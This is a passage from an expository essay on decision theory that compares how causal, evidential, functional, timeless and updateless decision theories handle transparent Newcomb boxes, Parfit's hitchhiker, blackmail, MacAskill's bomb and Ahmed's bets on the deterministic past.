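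The best policy also depends on which situation the Predictor considers. Suppose she fills box B only if she expects that you would leave the thousand if you saw that box B was empty. The best policy is then to leave with nothing if box B is empty and take both boxes if it is full. A perfect Predictor would fill box B for you, and you would collect $1,001,000.

### Why causal and evidential agents take both

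Suppose that, under Yudkowsky and Soares's rule, an agent sees the million in box B. A causal agent values both boxes at $1,001,000 and box B alone at $1,000,000, so he takes both. An evidential agent assigns the same values, so she takes both too. In the original problem she took only box B because doing so was evidence that it held the million, but now she can see the contents, and her choice gives her no further evidence about them. The Predictor foresees these choices, so both agents nearly always find box B empty.

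Yudkowsky and Soares think the evidential agent's position is especially awkward because she would pay not to look. If she wore a blindfold, and the Predictor forecast her choice while wearing it, she would take one box and expect $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she looked. Economists usually assume that a rational agent never expects to be worse off for having more information, since she can always ignore it. The evidential agent can't ignore it, because her theory requires her to use the probabilities she has after looking.

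Yudkowsky and Soares admit that most people think you should take both boxes here. FDT recommends leaving the thousand, even though you can see the million. They defend this recommendation by pointing to a problem in which many people have the opposite instinct.

### A ride out of the desert

The problem comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. You are dying in a desert when a driver offers to take you to town if you withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and give it to her. She won't be able to make you pay, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether you are lying. Dying would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. You are now in town, at the cash machine.

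Causal and evidential agents keep their money, since paying would gain them nothing. But in the desert they could predict that they wouldn't pay, so they couldn't honestly promise to, and the driver would usually have left them there.

The driver rescues you if she foresees that you will give up $1,000 once you are safe, just as the Predictor fills the box if she foresees that you will give up $1,000 once you see the million. If you count being left in the desert as zero, people who would pay average 0.99 × $999,000 = $989,010, and people who would refuse average 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000. The difference is $979,010, the same as the difference between the first and third policies in the table.

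Many people would nevertheless pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because the money in the box is vivid in one story and death is vivid in the other, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions about these problems deserve little weight.

But the feeling of betrayal may be a good reason to pay. If keeping your word to the driver matters more to you than $1,000, you should pay even according to CDT. Schwarz would design agents that follow CDT and care about other people. You can learn about FDT from the hitchhiker case only if the passenger cares about nothing except survival and money, and it is less obvious that she should pay.

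Human passengers may not have much choice about how they persuade the driver. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, a defence of a modified FDT from July 2026, points out that most people can't simply make themselves look trustworthy. But they may be able to become willing to pay, for instance by dwelling on how grateful they will be.

### "If I didn't pay, I would have died"

At the cash machine, an FDT agent supposes that her decision procedure outputs "refuse" when she is safely in town. In that case, the driver would probably have noticed this in the desert and driven away. She concludes that if she weren't going to pay, she would probably have died, so she pays.

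The obvious objection is that she has already survived, and she knows that nothing she does at the machine can put her back in the desert.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply that she isn't confused about this. In their account, an agent imagines situations in order to compare options, and she doesn't have to believe they are real. The causal agent who refuses to pay also imagines something that won't happen, namely paying, but he holds fixed what he has seen. The FDT agent instead holds fixed the link between her procedure and the driver's forecast, so she has to imagine having seen something else.

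Schwarz's more precise objection is that if you refused at the machine, you would be at the machine. But FDT evaluates refusing by considering a situation in which you never reach the machine and so never refuse. He recommends giving up claims about what would happen if you refused and asking instead what would happen if FDT recommended refusing.

The change makes the reasoning easier to accept. "If I refused now, I would have died" sounds false, but "if I had been going to refuse, she would have left me there" sounds true, and the driver's skill supports it. Schwarz allows that the first sentence can also be read this way if the forecaster is very reliable. People reason the same way when they say that Jim would ask Jack for help only if the two hadn't quarrelled. A causal agent can accept the second sentence too, but he denies that it gives him a reason to pay now that he is in town.

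### Acts and policies

The causal agent at the cash machine updates on what he sees and then looks for the best act, while the FDT agent looks for the policy that was best before anyone knew what she would see, and then does what that policy prescribes for what she sees.

The value of a policy in the transparent problem is:

P(you see a full box) × what you take if it is full + P(you see an empty box) × what you take if it is empty

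Usually the probability of seeing something doesn't depend on how you would react to it. You can then find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, so the two methods agree. With transparent boxes, your policy affects what you are likely to see. If you plan to take both boxes when you see the million, you get $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 when the box is full, but your chance of seeing a full box falls from 99% to 1%. An agent who updates first treats that chance as 100%, so it ignores the drop.

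MacAskill suspects that judging choices by their value before you have seen anything would make people ignore what they learn. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he imagines someone who expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, then tries both and prefers hummus. Her earlier beliefs would still recommend avocado, but she should obviously have the hummus. Abram Demski answers in the comments that even before she tasted either, "eat whichever you turn out to like" was a better policy than "eat avocado whatever happens", so choosing a policy in advance doesn't prevent her from using what she learns.

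### What the timeless theories recommend

Yudkowsky's 2010 formula for TDT doesn't specify whether you should first treat everything you have seen as settled, so it can be read in two ways here. Andy took his state at 7:00 as given before he compared his options. If you likewise take it as given that you saw the million, box B is full whatever your computation outputs, and you should take both boxes.

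On the other reading, seeing the million is one of the inputs to your computation. The Predictor predicted what that computation would output, and left box B empty if the output was "both". So the contents of box B depend on the output even though you can see them, and you should take only box B.

The second reading fits better with Yudkowsky's larger aims. The payoffs depend only on what you decide or would decide, so Gloria, the agent who always makes the most rewarding decision in such problems, would leave the thousand. An agent who followed the first reading would wish she had bound herself to leave it, and Yudkowsky faults CDT for this. *Pragmatic FDT* also groups TDT with its successors among the theories that can seem irrational once you know how things turned out.

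Updateless decision theory (UDT), which grew out of a 2009 proposal by Wei Dai, removes the ambiguity. An updateless agent compares whole policies using the probabilities she had before any observation, then follows the best one whatever she sees. She takes one box if it is full and pays the driver. Demski calls UDT "optimal" in the sense that it has the highest expected value under those original probabilities. In game theory terms, her plan must be the best from the start of the game, but not necessarily from every later point.

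FDT reaches the same verdicts in a slightly different way. An FDT agent sets the output of her procedure only for the observation she makes, whether that is a full box or an empty one. She then recomputes everything that depends on that output, including what she would have seen. Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer her to choose a whole policy, but that, as far as they can tell, this matters only in some problems with several agents.

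### Refusing a blackmailer who has already written

Yudkowsky and Soares also apply FDT to blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost you and her $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that will publish it unless you send her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop it once it is running. She starts it only if she predicts that you will pay. You have just received her letter.

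Causal and evidential agents pay, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. An FDT agent refuses, because blackmailers seldom write to people who would refuse. Suppose the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability *e*. A policy of refusing then costs *e* × $1,000,000 on average and a policy of paying costs $1,000, so the agent refuses if *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, for example, refusing costs an average of $900. She refuses even after receiving the letter, when she can tell that the blackmailer has misjudged her and that refusing will cost her $1,000,000.

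Schwarz thinks this is insane. In his version, you can escape ruin by paying $1 to a blackmailer who is very reliable but not perfect, and nobody will ever blackmail you again. You might not have received the letter if you had been a different sort of person, but he can't see how that is relevant once you have it, since you can no longer avoid being blackmailed. He admits that he can't prove this from premises Yudkowsky and Soares would accept.

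He also questions whether FDT agents do better. Among people who have received such a letter, causal agents lose $1 and FDT agents lose everything. FDT agents do better only if you also count the cases in which they receive no letter. Schwarz would rather test theories on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how people came to face them, and he thinks CDT generally does best on that test. A defender of FDT would reply, as Soares does about the lottery, that how you decide affects which problems you face.

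Another of Schwarz's examples is harder for FDT. You are deciding whether to have children, and you know they would make you miserable. You also have reason to think your father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, you would probably not exist, and you would rather exist miserably than not exist. FDT therefore tells you to have children, which leaves you miserable, while someone with the same father who follows causal decision theory has no children and is happy.

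The causal son benefits from a father who reasoned differently from him. If every generation reasoned as the son does, there would be few sons to benefit. A commenter on Schwarz's post makes much the same point. But this doesn't show that the son does anything wrong, because his father's decision is in the past and the son knows that he exists.

### A bomb in plain sight

In MacAskill's best-known example against FDT, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated you to predict which you would take. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted that you would take Right, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take Left. She is wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right.

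You are the last person in the universe, and you have a happy life ahead of you. Nobody will ever predict your choices again, so you can't gain a reputation by what you do.

FDT recommends Left. The reasoning is the same as for the hitchhiker, and these are the possible results:

| What you would do on seeing the bomb | If the prediction is correct | If the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Right | There is a bomb, and you pay $100 | There is no bomb, and you can take Left for nothing |
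| Take Left | There is no bomb, and you take Left for nothing | There is a bomb, and you burn to death |

Someone with the first policy almost always loses $100, while someone with the second has one chance in a trillion trillion of burning to death. The second policy is better as long as you price your death below $100 trillion trillion. People routinely accept far greater risks to save less money, for instance by driving to a cheaper shop.

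MacAskill thinks the recommendation is worse than anything CDT or EDT has been accused of. It violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. If you are certain what situation you are in and what each option will get you, you should take the option that gets you most. Here you are certain that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100, so by this principle you should take Right.

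Schwarz's own examples are the letter and the transparent boxes, but he would reject Left for the same reason. Defenders of FDT don't accept the principle. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) gives counterexamples to the older theories, including one in which the best act is causally dominated.

MacAskill doesn't deny that it is useful to be someone who takes Left. He proposes using CDT to assess both acts and character traits, a view he calls global CDT. Under this view, it may be best to be the sort of person who pays the driver, but it is still wrong to pay once you are in town.

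### What the simulation sees

A commenter on MacAskill's essay points out that the original example leaves out whether the simulated person saw a bomb when the predictor ran her simulation, which is an important detail.

If the simulated person saw no bomb, they would have taken Left, which was free and looked harmless. A bomb can then be in Left only because the predictor made a mistake, and your reaction to seeing it had no effect on her forecast. In this case UDT recommends Right, and there is no dispute.

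For FDT to recommend Left, the forecast must be about what you do when you see the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* rewrites the example to make this explicit. It also replaces the $100 with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up.

The note raises a similar difficulty. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defended FDT against MacAskill in August 2025, and a reader of that post imagined someone who always does the opposite of what the note predicts. If the predictor always left a truthful note, she would always be wrong about this person, so she couldn't be as accurate as MacAskill stipulates. *Pragmatic FDT* concludes that for the note to be informative, the predictor must consider what you would do if you saw it, and leave both the bomb and the note only if you would choose Right.

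Demski thinks this kind of detail is essential. He holds that anyone who poses a decision problem should have a reliable procedure for putting agents into it, and that theories should be judged by how their followers do under that procedure. He cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017) for examples in which the procedure fails for agents who follow certain theories. If nobody can put a theory's followers into a bad situation, that can be an advantage of the theory.

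### One case in a trillion trillion

The procedure can still work for the bomb, because the predictor can err, but it puts a person who would take Left in front of a bomb only once in a trillion trillion attempts. Demski compares MacAskill to a gambler who loses a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour, and then complains that the bet was irrational.

The comparison leaves out that the person looking at the bomb can still take Right and lose only $100, whereas a gambler who has lost can't take back his bet. She is more like a gambler who sees the dice land badly and then has to decide whether to pay. Demski can reply that nobody will offer good odds to gamblers who refuse to pay when they lose. That is a good reason to want to be someone who pays, but it doesn't show that paying is rational once the dice have landed and nobody will ever bet with you again.

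*Pragmatic FDT* compares the bomb to ransomware. A criminal can lock a company's files and demand $100, but he loses something when an attack fails, so he first predicts whether the company will pay. He almost never attacks a company that would refuse. If he misjudges such a company once and attacks it, the company suffers a loss, but its policy is still a good one. The post concludes that "critics judge the branch; defenders judge the policy", and that the word "rational" doesn't determine which of them is right.

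Refusing a ransom seems sensible partly because companies expect further attacks and other criminals will hear about the refusal. MacAskill removed both reasons by making you the last person in the universe. FDT's argument doesn't rely on these reasons, but they account for much of the comparison's appeal.

The blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026) gives an example in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* to which the appeal to rarity doesn't apply. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time wakes only the people she predicts will painfully cut off a leg thirty years later, for no further benefit. You have now been awake for thirty years, and according to FDT, you should cut off your leg.

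Almost everyone awake in this story will cut off a leg, so an FDT agent can expect to face the choice. Her defender has to say that thirty years awake are worth a leg, just as the ride was worth $1,000. The two cases have the same structure, so if you would pay the driver but keep your leg, you may be paying because you promised, or because $1,000 isn't much to lose, rather than because of FDT.

### Whether you might be the simulation

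*Critiques of FDT* offers a different defence. MacAskill writes that an FDT agent takes Left in full knowledge that she will burn to death. But the predictor simulated her, and the simulated person saw the same bomb, so the agent can't tell whether she is the simulated person or the real one. If she is simulated, taking Left burns nobody and saves the real person $100.

This helps less than it seems to. Suppose you think you are equally likely to be simulated or real, and you care about the real person either way. Taking Left then has an even chance of saving $100 or burning someone to death, so you should take Right.

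Your estimate should also depend on what you expect to do. If you are confident that you will take Left, the real person will almost never see a bomb, so you are almost certainly simulated and Left is safe. If you expect to take Right, both the simulated person and the real one will see a bomb, and Left is far too dangerous. Either way, you have reason to do what you already expected to do. Uncertainty about which person you are can therefore support a decision to take Left that you have already made, but it doesn't give a causal agent a reason to make that decision.

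Bentham's Bulldog raises two further objections. We can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, in which case you know you aren't in it. The argument also fails, as with Andy's copy, if the simulated person cares only about herself. A commenter on MacAskill's essay agrees that people may well be selfish in this way. UDT ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is you, so it effectively makes you care about your copies as much as yourself. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would bind herself to take Left if she could do so before opening her eyes.

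A reader of *Critiques of FDT* points out that the defence also fails if the predictor analysed your brain without simulating you, even though FDT still recommends Left in that case. Others in the same discussion agree that FDT doesn't depend on your being unsure whether you are a simulation.

### What the bomb tells the person who sees it

Suppose you have always followed FDT, and that before entering the room you were willing to give odds of a million to one that you would take Left on seeing a bomb. Now you see one. The bomb was practically certain to be there if you are going to take Right, but had only a one in a trillion trillion chance of being there if you are going to take Left. This is much stronger evidence about what you will do than your earlier confidence was, so the odds are now about a billion billion to one that you will take Right.

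You might also doubt the story about the predictor. Perhaps the predictor was a fraud, and the bomb would have been there whatever you decided. If you value your life at $10 million, taking Left is worth the risk only if the chance of this is below 1 in 100,000. Nobody could be that sure about a dead stranger's methods from a note. A reader of *Critiques of FDT* similarly argues that even slight uncertainty about the situation makes Left too dangerous. In practice an FDT agent should almost certainly take Right, but this doesn't help with MacAskill's example, in which you have no such doubts.

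*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* imagines someone who accepts every detail of the story. He sees that he would have committed himself to Left to avoid the cleaning, and that the predictor has made her one mistake. He weeps, reaches for the other box, finds that he can't betray his past self, and takes the bomb. The post presents this as loyalty to a commitment rather than as a rational choice in the ordinary sense. That makes his behaviour easier to understand, but it doesn't explain why someone should take Left if they never made such a commitment, or if they think a promise to oneself can lapse when keeping it would be fatal.

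His situation also differs from the hitchhiker's in a way that matters for timeless control. The hitchhiker who pays can say that she is alive because the driver foresaw what her procedure would output. Someone who sees the million and leaves the thousand can say that the million is there for the same kind of reason. In both cases the agent observes a fact that agrees with her decision, and the decision helps to explain it. But if someone takes Left when the bomb is there, the predictor expected her to take Right. The contents of the box don't match the output of her procedure, so this time her procedure failed to determine them. She can still say that her policy was good, but not that taking Left settles what is in the box.

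## A bet on the distant past

In the cases so far, a Predictor, a gene or a soda has linked a choice to an earlier fact. In a deterministic universe, every choice would be linked to the past even without them, because earlier states of the world would have settled that choice. If your decision procedure can determine what is in box B, perhaps it can also determine facts about the past that nobody used to predict anything.

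### A raised hand and the universe a billion years ago

Gary Drescher, who devised the transparent boxes, argued for this in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics take some states of the universe to one in which his right hand is up exactly a billion years later, and the rest to one in which it is not. If he wants, on a whim, the universe of a billion years ago to have been in a state of the first kind, he only has to raise his hand, and he can keep it down if he prefers the second kind.

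Drescher says he has exactly as much choice about that ancient state as about his hand, since both are equally fixed. He doesn't think he changes the past or causes anything in it. But if he kept his hand down because the past can't change, he would be giving up something he wanted for no reason, as other fatalists do.

Drescher's example involves a physical difference in the distant past, not just a different way of describing it. You could in principle list all the past states that lead to a raised hand by giving the position and motion of every particle, without mentioning hands. If the laws hold and he keeps his hand down, the universe was not in any of the states on the list. By contrast, if you have a child today, it becomes true that your great-grandmother was going to have a great-great-grandchild, but her life would have been the same if you had stayed childless.

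Drescher thinks the money in Newcomb's problem depends on the same sort of fact. His Predictor takes a snapshot of your surroundings a few minutes before you choose and simulates what happens next. You take only box B if and only if the snapshot shows a state that leads to that choice, and in that case the box contains the million. Arbital uses the example to answer the complaint that the crucial fact lies in the past, arguing that by choosing today, you control what was true yesterday about how you would choose.

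A reader of *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* asked Yudkowsky whether his theory covered the raised hand, and he agreed that it did. He answered that the state of the universe a billion years ago is fixed, and so is the mathematical function that takes this state and gives the answer "hand up" or "hand down". But you could know the state completely without knowing the answer, just as you could inspect the calculators without knowing the product. He said you have "logical control" over the answer because working it out involves working out your decision. He added that you could regard the universe as "a big mathematical function containing a copy of you".

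Yudkowsky's wording makes a smaller claim about the past than Drescher's example suggests, because it keeps the ancient state the same and varies what that state leads to. On this view, if you had kept your hand down, the particles would have been where they were but would have led to a lowered hand. That is mathematically impossible, like 1033 being composite, but an FDT agent already has to imagine such things. What the past leads to depends on you, but it is misleading to call this control over where the particles were.

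Drescher prefers to say that we have "a choice about" the past. A participant in the discussion with Yudkowsky recommended this wording because "control" suggests causing. Yudkowsky replied that "choose" suggests several open possibilities, and that "control" fits a deterministic world better. Another reader asked whether the example could be reworded so that anyone would notice a difference.

### Ahmed's two bets

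In *Causal Decision Theory is false*, the philosopher Arif Ahmed describes a bet on the past. A bookmaker has a statement written on a slip of paper in his pocket, and you must take one of two bets that it is true. In Bet 1, you stake $1 at odds of 10 to 1. In Bet 2, you stake $10 at odds of 1 to 10. The statement is that the past state of the world was one that would cause you to take Bet 2.

| | The statement is true | The statement is false |
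|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | Win $10 | Lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | Win $1 | Lose $10 |

Bet 1 leaves you $9 better off in either column. Nothing you do now affects the past, so a causal agent gives the statement the same probability, *q*, whichever bet he takes:

Bet 1: *q* × $10 − (1 − *q*) × $1 = $11*q* − $1

Bet 2: *q* × $1 − (1 − *q*) × $10 = $11*q* − $10

A causal agent takes Bet 1. But if determinism is true and you take Bet 1, the past did not determine that you would take Bet 2, so the statement is false and you lose $1. If you take Bet 2, the statement is true and you win $1. You can know all this before you choose. A bookmaker could therefore win $1 from any causal agent each time they played.

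You take Bet 1 by raising your hand and Bet 2 by lowering it. The word "cause" is too loose for Ahmed's purposes, so he replaces the statement with the more careful claim that the state of the world on Christmas Day, 10 million BC, together with the actual laws of nature, guarantees that you lower your hand now. Whether this is true depends only on how things were on that day, which makes it a very clear case of a fact beyond your influence.

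The bet has the same structure as Newcomb's problem. The truth of the statement is worth $11 to you whichever bet you take, and corresponds to the million. Bet 1 adds a sure $9, which corresponds to the thousand. The statement matches your choice perfectly here, but if it matched only most of the time, the break-even accuracy would be one half plus 9/22, or about 91%.

Ahmed nevertheless thinks his example is a stronger argument against CDT. Many people take both boxes even against an infallible Predictor, but everyone he asked about the bets, "in philosophy seminars and in pubs", preferred Bet 2. The causal decision theorists among them insisted that their theory must somehow agree. It is also easy to dismiss belief in an infallible Predictor as fantasy, but plenty of sensible people believe that the world is deterministic and that they still make choices.

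A causal decision theorist might say that nobody in a deterministic world really chooses, so his theory doesn't apply. Ahmed replies that a theory of choice ought to advise people like us whatever physics turns out to be, and that the difficulty doesn't need determinism anyway. Suppose the laws only make some past fact 20% likely given that you take one bet and 80% likely given that you take the other:

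| | The fact held | The fact did not hold | Average for those who take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bet | Win $3 | Lose $1 | Lose $0.20 |
| Second bet | Win $1 | Lose $3 | Win $0.20 |

CDT still recommends the first bet, which is $2 better in either column.

### How would anyone settle the bet?

Wolfgang Schwarz, the two-boxer who objects to refusing blackmail, is not persuaded. In *Fixing the Past and the Laws*, he argues that the first wording makes Bet 2 look better than it should. If the statement says that the past causes you to lower your hand, it implies that you will lower your hand, so you can make the statement false by raising your hand. The statement is therefore within your control, and CDT already recommends Bet 2.

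He thinks the mention of the "actual" laws in the careful version is similarly ambiguous. Suppose you can bet that everything is as it actually is. You can't lose. But if you had bet the other way, at least your bet would have been different, so it seems you would have won that bet too. CDT then appears to recommend betting against a logical truth. The puzzle arises because "everything is as it actually is" is trivially true of the world you are in, but when you consider the alternatives, the phrase still refers to that one world.

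His other objection is that nobody can inspect the universe of 10 million BC, so the bookmaker would presumably pay according to whether your hand is up. Your winnings would then depend on your hand and not on the distant past, which makes the choice obvious. To avoid this problem, Schwarz drops the bet and imagines that you strongly want the world of 10,000 years ago to have been in a state that leads to your lowering your hand, but that you also enjoy raising it. This case looks to him like Newcomb's problem, with the ancient state in place of the prediction. He leans toward raising the hand, though without much confidence.

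The point about payment is a good one, because a bookmaker who pays according to the past, and not according to your hand, has to know the ancient state and work out what it leads to. He would be a Predictor, and he could put your winnings for each bet in sealed envelopes before you were born. Some people who prefer Bet 2 might then feel the usual temptation to take the extra $9. The agreement Ahmed found in seminars and pubs is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though this doesn't show that Bet 1 is right.

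### What would have been different?

CDT recommends Bet 1 because it assumes that the past would have been the same if you had chosen differently. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow shows why somebody has to give up something here. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, considers three claims about a deterministic world in which you could have chosen otherwise:

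- No law of nature would have been broken.
- The universe would have begun in the same way.
- Something would have been different.

Each sounds right, but the same beginning and the same unbroken laws lead to the same history, including the same choice. *Decision-making under determinism*, another post by Schwarz, puts the difficulty in terms of control. A causal agent wants to hold the past and the laws fixed, because he can't affect either. But together they entail what he does, which he has to vary.

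David Lewis gives up the first claim. In his account, if you had chosen differently, the past would have been the same until shortly before the act, when a small miracle would have occurred, perhaps a neuron firing that in fact didn't. After that, the laws would have held again. The Predictor filled box B or left it empty before the miracle, so its contents would have been the same, and you should take both boxes.

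Ahmed uses the miracle to make Bet 1 look worse still. Suppose you are going to lower your hand, so the statement is true. If you raised it instead, the ancient past would be the same, the statement would still be true, and you would win $10. But this could happen only if a law of nature had been broken. So a causal agent who takes Bet 1 is in effect betting $1 at 10 to 1 that a law will be broken, though he is certain that none will be.

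Terence Horgan gave up the second claim in 1981, in a paper on Newcomb's problem. He used *backtracking* counterfactuals, in which supposing that the present were different involves supposing that the past was different too. For example, if you took only box B, the Predictor would have foreseen it, so the box would be full. With these counterfactuals, the CDT formula recommends one-boxing and Bet 2. Ahmed says such a theory would no longer deserve to be called causal. Horgan later described the dispute between one-boxers and two-boxers as a stalemate.

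Someone who lets the past vary doesn't have to side with Horgan about the box. Cian Dorr argued in 2016 that if you had acted differently, no law would have been broken and the past would have been different all the way back, but only microscopically. McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, describes the imagined world as matching ours in its large-scale history but not its small-scale history. Whether a box contains a million dollars is part of large-scale history. So if you had taken one box instead of two, some particles would have been elsewhere in 10 million BC, but box B would still have been empty and the Predictor would have been wrong.

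| | What would have been different before you chose | Ahmed's bet | Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewis | A small miracle just before the act | Bet 1 | Both boxes |
| Dorr | Microscopic details of the whole past | Bet 2 | Both boxes |
| Horgan | The past, including the forecast | Bet 2 | Only box B |
| Yudkowsky | The output of a computation, wherever anyone ran or predicted it | Bet 2 | Only box B |

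Dorr's row matters most for timeless control. Drescher treats his conclusion about the box as if it followed from the raised-hand case, but someone can grant that the past would have been different and still deny that the million would have been there. To justify one-boxing, you also have to assume that the Predictor would still have been right if you had chosen differently, and determinism alone doesn't imply that.

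Schwarz's further complaint about Dorr's version of CDT is that if you lower your hand and the past turns out to have been as you wished, it wasn't that way because you lowered your hand. Your act had no good result, so he can't see what recommends it. A timeless agent would answer that something good can depend on how she decides even if her act doesn't produce it, but this is just what two-boxers dispute.

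### Repairs that keep the laws

Lewis's miracle causes trouble for CDT even if nobody bets on the past. In an example that Gallow adapts from Ahmed, you are certain that the laws of nature are deterministic and never broken. One bet pays $10 if there is no miracle and nothing if there is. The other pays $1 if there is no miracle and $11 if there is. You should obviously take the first. But according to Lewis, if you take the first and get $10, there would have been a miracle if you had taken the second, so you would have got $11. If you take the second and get $1, there would have been a miracle if you had taken the first, so you would have got nothing. The second bet looks $1 better either way, so CDT recommends it.

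Dorr's account avoids this but fails on a matching bet. Suppose you are certain exactly how the universe began, and the payoffs depend on whether it began that way rather than on whether a miracle occurs. If choosing differently would have required a different beginning, the same steps lead you to the bet that pays $1. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, uses Ahmed's original stakes in another case against Dorr's account. He keeps the actual state of the world yesterday fixed in the statement and lets the laws vary.

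One of several attempts to mend CDT is Williamson and Sandgren's *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), which adds impossible worlds where the laws and the past are as they actually are, but you do something they rule out. With this change, CDT no longer implies that a scientist who is nearly certain of a deterministic theory would do at least as well by denying it in print as by endorsing it. The contents of the predictor's box would still be the same whatever you chose, so you should still take both boxes. But holding the past fixed doesn't remove the case for Bet 1, and Williamson and Sandgren offer a separate solution for bets on the past.

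To keep all three of his claims, Gallow gives up a rule that most logicians would readily accept, that if two things would have been true, so would whatever follows from them together. For McNamara, what we hold fixed when we ask what would have happened depends on the context. Both want to keep the causal answer to Newcomb's problem and avoid foolish bets.

Kment proposes a larger change. He thinks you should follow EDT on the assumption that facts beyond your influence determine your act, follow CDT on the assumption that they don't, and average the two results, weighted by how likely you think each assumption is. Someone certain of determinism should then take Bet 2 and, by the same rule, only box B, while someone certain that nothing determined her choice should take both boxes. It is odd for the right number of boxes to depend on your opinion of fundamental physics, especially since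 a Predictor could be just as accurate whether or not determinism is true.

Elga (2022), in *Confession of a causal decision theorist*, considers all theories that value an option by what you should expect on the supposition that you take it. He proves that no such theory can recommend both sensible bets on deterministic laws and taking two boxes in a suitable version of Newcomb's problem. McNamara's shifting contexts are one way around the proof, an idea Elga had already mentioned as worth exploring. One-boxers don't need a way around it, since they reject taking two boxes anyway.

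### An evidential moral

Ahmed points out that EDT recommends Bet 2, but he doesn't conclude that you control the past. He explains CDT's mistake with a story about tennis. An oracle tells you that Federer will win 95% of his future matches against Nadal, and that Nadal will win all those on clay. Their next match is on clay. It would be foolish to bet on Federer because of his overall record when you know that Nadal will win on clay. In Ahmed's view, a causal agent makes the same mistake by comparing how the two bets do across many worlds the agent knows aren't actual, instead of asking how they do in the actual one.

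In his 2014 book, Ahmed says we should think of a decision as a choice between roads that were separate all along, each with its own past, rather than as a fork in one road. On this view, you find out which road you have been on by choosing, so you should choose the one you would be glad to find yourself on. The view doesn't require anything to depend on your reasoning in a special way.

A timeless agent also takes Bet 2, since the statement is about where the ancient state leads, and that depends on what her procedure outputs. The original bet therefore can't show which of the two theories is right, but a version with chances can. Suppose the past fact is which soda people drank before the trial, and that 80% of those who take the second bet had one soda and 80% of those who take the first had the other. An evidential agent takes the second bet because she expects to gain 20 cents from it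 and to lose 20 cents on the first. A timeless agent takes the first, for the same reason that she ate vanilla ice cream in the soda trial.

If Ahmed's argument works, it removes an objection to timeless control by giving people a reason to doubt that they should always hold the past fixed. It doesn't support timeless control, because someone who has that doubt can treat their choices as evidence about the past, as Ahmed does, without appealing to control.

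### Jumping to get a net

Even if the past would have been different if you had acted differently, it doesn't follow that you control it. McNamara retells an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Fred stands at the edge of a high roof with no net below, then steps back. You say that if he had jumped, he would have died. A friend who knows Fred says he would have lived, because he isn't suicidal and would have jumped only if there had been a net.

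Both remarks are reasonable, because you hold the street fixed and your friend holds Fred's character fixed. But if Fred hears your friend and jumps so that there will have been a net, he dies. The link between his jumping and the net depended on his jumping for the usual reason, so it fails when he tries to use it.

This suggests a test of whether the link survives when people act for the sake of the earlier fact. Huw Price, working partly with Peter Menzies, built a theory of causation on a similar idea. As Ahmed describes it, one thing causally depends on another if the two stay correlated even on the hypothesis that a free agent directly controls the second. Fred's net fails the test. The gum gene also fails if people who want to seem free of it can stop chewing. Box B passes if the Predictor foresees even the choices of people who take one box solely to find it full. The raised hand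 also passes, because in a deterministic world the ancient state leads to whatever Drescher does, even on a whim.

Price's theory allows causes to come after their effects. He has argued that in some quantum experiments, the later setting of a detector may influence the earlier state of a particle. If a choice can likewise influence what is already in box B, then a causal agent should take only one box, and causal decision theory and EDT largely agree. Ahmed finds this hard to believe when he applies it to his own bet, because in a deterministic world every human act would be a cause of all the past events that determined it. He would no longer call that a theory of causation, though he admits he can't prove where the limit lies.

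A timeless agent can use Price's test without accepting his conclusion. She can base her decision on whether the link survives the test, and leave open whether to call it causal.

### The chief who goes on dancing

Michael Dummett asked in *Bringing About the Past* (1964) whether anyone could sensibly act to make something have already happened. He imagines a tribe that sends its young men on a lion hunt to prove their courage. They travel for two days, hunt for two days and travel home for two days. The chief dances for all six days to make them brave. When visitors point out that the hunt is over by the fifth day, the chief answers that the results were bad in the years when he stopped early.

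The visitors might argue that the men have already been brave or not, so the last two days of dancing are either unnecessary or useless. Dummett points out that the same argument would make it pointless to take shelter during an air raid, since either you will be killed or you won't. If that is a bad reason for not taking shelter, the visitors need a better reason for telling the chief to stop dancing.

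They could instead challenge him to dance after they have learned that the men were cowards. If he dances and the men were cowards, the connection looks weaker. If he keeps finding that he can't dance on such days, then dancing is apparently not something he is free to do. Or the report may turn out to be false each time. Dummett concludes that the chief's belief is coherent, but that he can't hold it while also believing two things that nearly everyone assumes: that he can dance whenever he chooses, and that he can find out whether the men were brave regardless of whether he intends to dance.

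We readily give up the second assumption for the future, since we expect what we know about tomorrow to depend partly on our plans, but we are reluctant to give it up for the past. In Newcomb's original problem, though, you can't look into box B before you choose, so the challenge can't begin. Drescher gives a related reason why the box has to be closed. If you could learn the result of the simulation, the simulation would have to predict how you would react to its own result.

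The transparent-box case fails Dummett's test. Someone who would take the thousand after seeing the million rarely gets the chance, but if she does, she shows that the link between choice and prediction can fail. This gives some support to taking one box when the money is hidden and both when it is visible. It also helps explain why the verdict in the bomb case is so hard to accept, since the person who sees the bomb knows the past fact before she acts.

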